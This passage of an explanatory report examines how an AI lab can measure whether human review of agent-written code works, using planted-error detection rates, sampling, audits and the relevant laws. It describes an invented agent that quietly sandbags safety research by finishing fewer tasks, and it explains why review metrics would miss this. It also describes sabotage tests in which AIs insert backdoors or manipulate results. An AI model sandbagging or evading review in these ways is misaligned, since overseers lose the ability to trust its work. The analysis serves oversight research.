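| True change in detection rate | Planted errors needed per quarter |
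|---|---|
| From 60% to 40% | 95 |
| From 60% to 50% | 385 |
| From 30% to 20% | 290 |

A slow decline is even harder to detect. If the rate falls by five percentage points each quarter, reviewers catch on average only 2.5 fewer of the 50 errors than the quarter before, which is too small a change to stand out. After a year, the rate would be 20 points lower.

The lab should compare each quarter's catch rate with a fixed baseline. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors during a stable first year, a drop to 22 out of 50 in a later quarter would be significant at the 5% level. The comparison is valid only if the new errors are about as hard to catch as those in the baseline.

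A lab doesn't have to use the 5% level, a convention for publishing research, to decide when to investigate. It could look into any quarter with 25 catches or fewer. If the true rate were still 60%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one quarter in ten. If the rate had fallen to 40%, the rule would flag the quarter 94% of the time.

Such an alarm should lead to a small check, such as planting another 50 errors and having experts audit 100 approved changes, before the lab reorganizes anything. A lab that tests five teams every quarter would have about two false alarms a year with this rule. That seems acceptable if the lab can notice a large fall within three months.

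The lab needs to count escaped defects over a fixed time window. If people find half of all escaped defects within 90 days and the rest over the following year, the newest changes will always seem to have fewer defects than older ones, only because people have had less time to find them. The lab can avoid this by counting only the defects that people find within 90 days of each merge, but it then has to wait three months for every result.

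### Should review that catches nothing go?

If unique catches fall to almost nothing because the AI has improved or other checks catch the same problems, the simplest response is to stop reviewing and save the time. In a study quoted by jc-aiwiki, Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits."

Review that adds nothing can also do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The promise of a human check then makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and helps both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when the algorithm fails. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely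 on it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may take the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blame that falls on the operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

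An engineer who has to approve 60 agent-written changes a day is in a similar position. If one of them corrupts a training run, her name will be on the approval. The lab can then blame her and leave the workload as it is, even though she didn't have time to read the change properly. If the lab measured detection rates at realistic workloads, it would at least know beforehand how much it could fairly expect of her.

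These arguments are strong against review that nobody has tested. They are weaker against review that works but seldom has anything to catch.

### Review as insurance

Human review that rarely changes an outcome could still be valuable if it stops a rare disaster that all the automated checks miss. Such a case is quite plausible, because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the models that write the code.

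Whether review is worth the time depends on how often reviewers would catch a rare disaster. Suppose a lab merges 50,000 changes a year and reading them takes 12,500 hours. Once a year, an agent makes a change that no automated check detects and that would set the lab back 100,000 hours. Review breaks even if reviewers would catch that change 12.5% of the time. If they would catch it 30% of the time, review saves 30,000 hours a year on average. At 5%, it saves only 5,000 hours, which is less than the time spent reading.

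A lab can't learn this probability from its ordinary records, because it might wait three years to see three such changes, but it can run a test. Another metric Chan and colleagues propose is the share of sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches when researchers tell an AI to subvert the company's research, for example by inserting a backdoor or manipulating results. They rate this as low to moderate in feasibility because the company has to build a safe copy of its research environment. The test also can't show whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

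Some labs already rely on review as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews among its "blocking interventions," along with sandboxing and the protection of model weights. A lab that uses review as part of its argument that a model is safe to use internally should know how often review works, even if it catches few bugs in an ordinary month.

The insurance argument also doesn't require people to read everything. If an agent has a persistent tendency that affects, say, 2% of its changes, people who study 150 randomly chosen changes carefully enough to recognize it have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A random sample would almost certainly miss a single disastrous change, so people also need to read the kinds of change that could do the most damage, such as changes to the code that monitors agents, before merging them.

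### A failure without a bug

Some failures don't leave a defect for anyone to find. In an invented example, an agent completes 60% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the lab presents the work as research on capabilities, but only 50% when the lab presents matched tasks as safety research. The agent never refuses a task or mentions that it is doing less. Anthropic considers a risk of this kind in its August report under the name "diffuse sandbagging." (Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could.)

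A reviewer would be unlikely to notice this difference in a single task. In a task with 20 graded items, the agent would complete about 12 with one framing and 10 with the other. Some of the work would be unfinished either way, and the finished work might all be correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lab would need about 385 graded items for each framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

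The three numbers in the decision table might not change either. Reviewers could find as many planted errors as before, and escaped defects could stay level, while the lab's safety research fell behind. To notice this, a lab would have to compare how much agents finish in different areas of research, or give them the same task described in different ways.

People might still notice that something was wrong if they follow the work as it happens, because they can see an agent give up on a solution that works. If they open only the final pull request, they see a modest amount of sound code.

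### Keeping people who understand the code

Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A lab can hand most of the control to automated checks and still have good reasons to keep understanding the process.

If agents start to behave strangely, the lab may not want to rely on other copies of the same agent to explain why. It will need people who can read the monitoring code and tell whether it works. They can't learn to do this in an afternoon if the codebase has grown for two years without them.

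The measurements also depend on experts to write realistic planted errors, decide whether an escaped defect was serious, and judge which of two research plans was better. A lab that loses its last experts can still produce a detection rate, but it won't know whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

The main objection is that programmers have managed without this kind of understanding before. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and software has improved as a result. Chan and colleagues similarly note that higher-level programming languages let developers write more complex programs that still behave roughly as intended. They add that automation could make oversight easier in some ways, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them all day, while human employees would not accept being monitored that way.

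The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing. A compiler translates instructions that a person has written, and thousands of programmers use the same one and report its bugs. An agent decides what to build, and its next version may decide differently. So the case for having people understand the code is strongest for a limited part of it, such as the programs that score experiments, start training runs and monitor the agents. People at a lab probably don't need to understand the plotting scripts.

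Ordinary review may be a poor way to keep this knowledge, because a reviewer who approves a change after skimming the agent's description learns little about the code. A lab might do better to have its engineers write or repair a component by hand a few times a year, and occasionally explain a recent change without help.

### When people aim for the number

Once a number affects someone's pay or reputation, they have a reason to improve the number without improving the review. Reviewers judged by how many defects they catch can report one bug as three. If the lab measures reading time, they can leave a change open on the screen without reading it.

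Planted errors are harder to cheat, but it can still be done. A reviewer could have an AI search every change for errors and report whatever it finds. Her detection rate would rise, although the lab could have gotten the same findings directly from the AI. The lab would see this only if it also measured unique catches. It is better to use all of these numbers to judge the process than to set individual rewards.

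Managers have similar temptations. A team that needs to keep its detection rate above 60% can plant easier errors, and a lab under pressure can decide that flaws in research plans don't count as defects. The people who choose the errors should therefore not work for whoever is responsible for the result. Before collecting data, the lab should also write down its definitions and what it will do if a number crosses its threshold.

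### A threshold of two

Anthropic's experience with another early-warning threshold shows how difficult this is in practice. That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how well people oversee it. An older version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, under the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when overall progress runs, or is likely to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

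In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate of the speedup factor there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

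In its November review, METR agreed the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed it, though she was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted evidence. By then, Anthropic had said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

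The available data can't settle such a close question. Lorica reports that estimates of the acceleration in the companion assessment ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. The figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. People applying a threshold like this can defend either answer, and the company has an interest in one of them.

A detection rate will often be just as close to the line. A lab could, for example, decide in advance to assume its reviewers have fallen below 40% unless the data make that unlikely. With 25 catches out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, so the lab would respond as if the rate were below 40% until it had tested more.

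### Who checks the lab's figures

Outside checks help only if the outsiders can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The terms of METR's recent work varied a good deal. For an October review of another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They based the review only on the company's internal report.

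For the November assessment, METR had much more access and spent 11 weeks on the work. Anthropic could redact information that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing. METR reports that Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence because confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

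Figures on human review should be easier to publish. A competitor would gain nothing useful from knowing that reviewers caught 31 of 50 planted errors. Chan and colleagues nevertheless rate defect data as moderately to highly sensitive, because it could reveal weak oversight. That possibility gives a company a reason to keep the data private and outsiders a reason to want to see it.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they can verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics. Such evaluators could choose the planted errors, draw the random samples and publish whether each result crossed its threshold, even if the code stayed confidential. This would also address most of the ways a lab could make its own results look better than they are.

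### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight, but mainly for uses of AI other than research. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and that the overseers can stay aware of automation bias. For some biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't specify how many errors these people should be able to catch.

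An agent that writes a lab's training code would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but they could meet these duties without measuring what their human reviewers contribute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer because it covers companies' use of their own models. Chan and colleagues note that large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms." A developer could mention human review in this description without reporting a detection rate. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a wrong conclusion about duplicate documents would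 clearly not meet that definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If a developer lists human review among its safeguards, an auditor could ask how many serious defects the reviewers catch, although neither law requires the developer to measure this.
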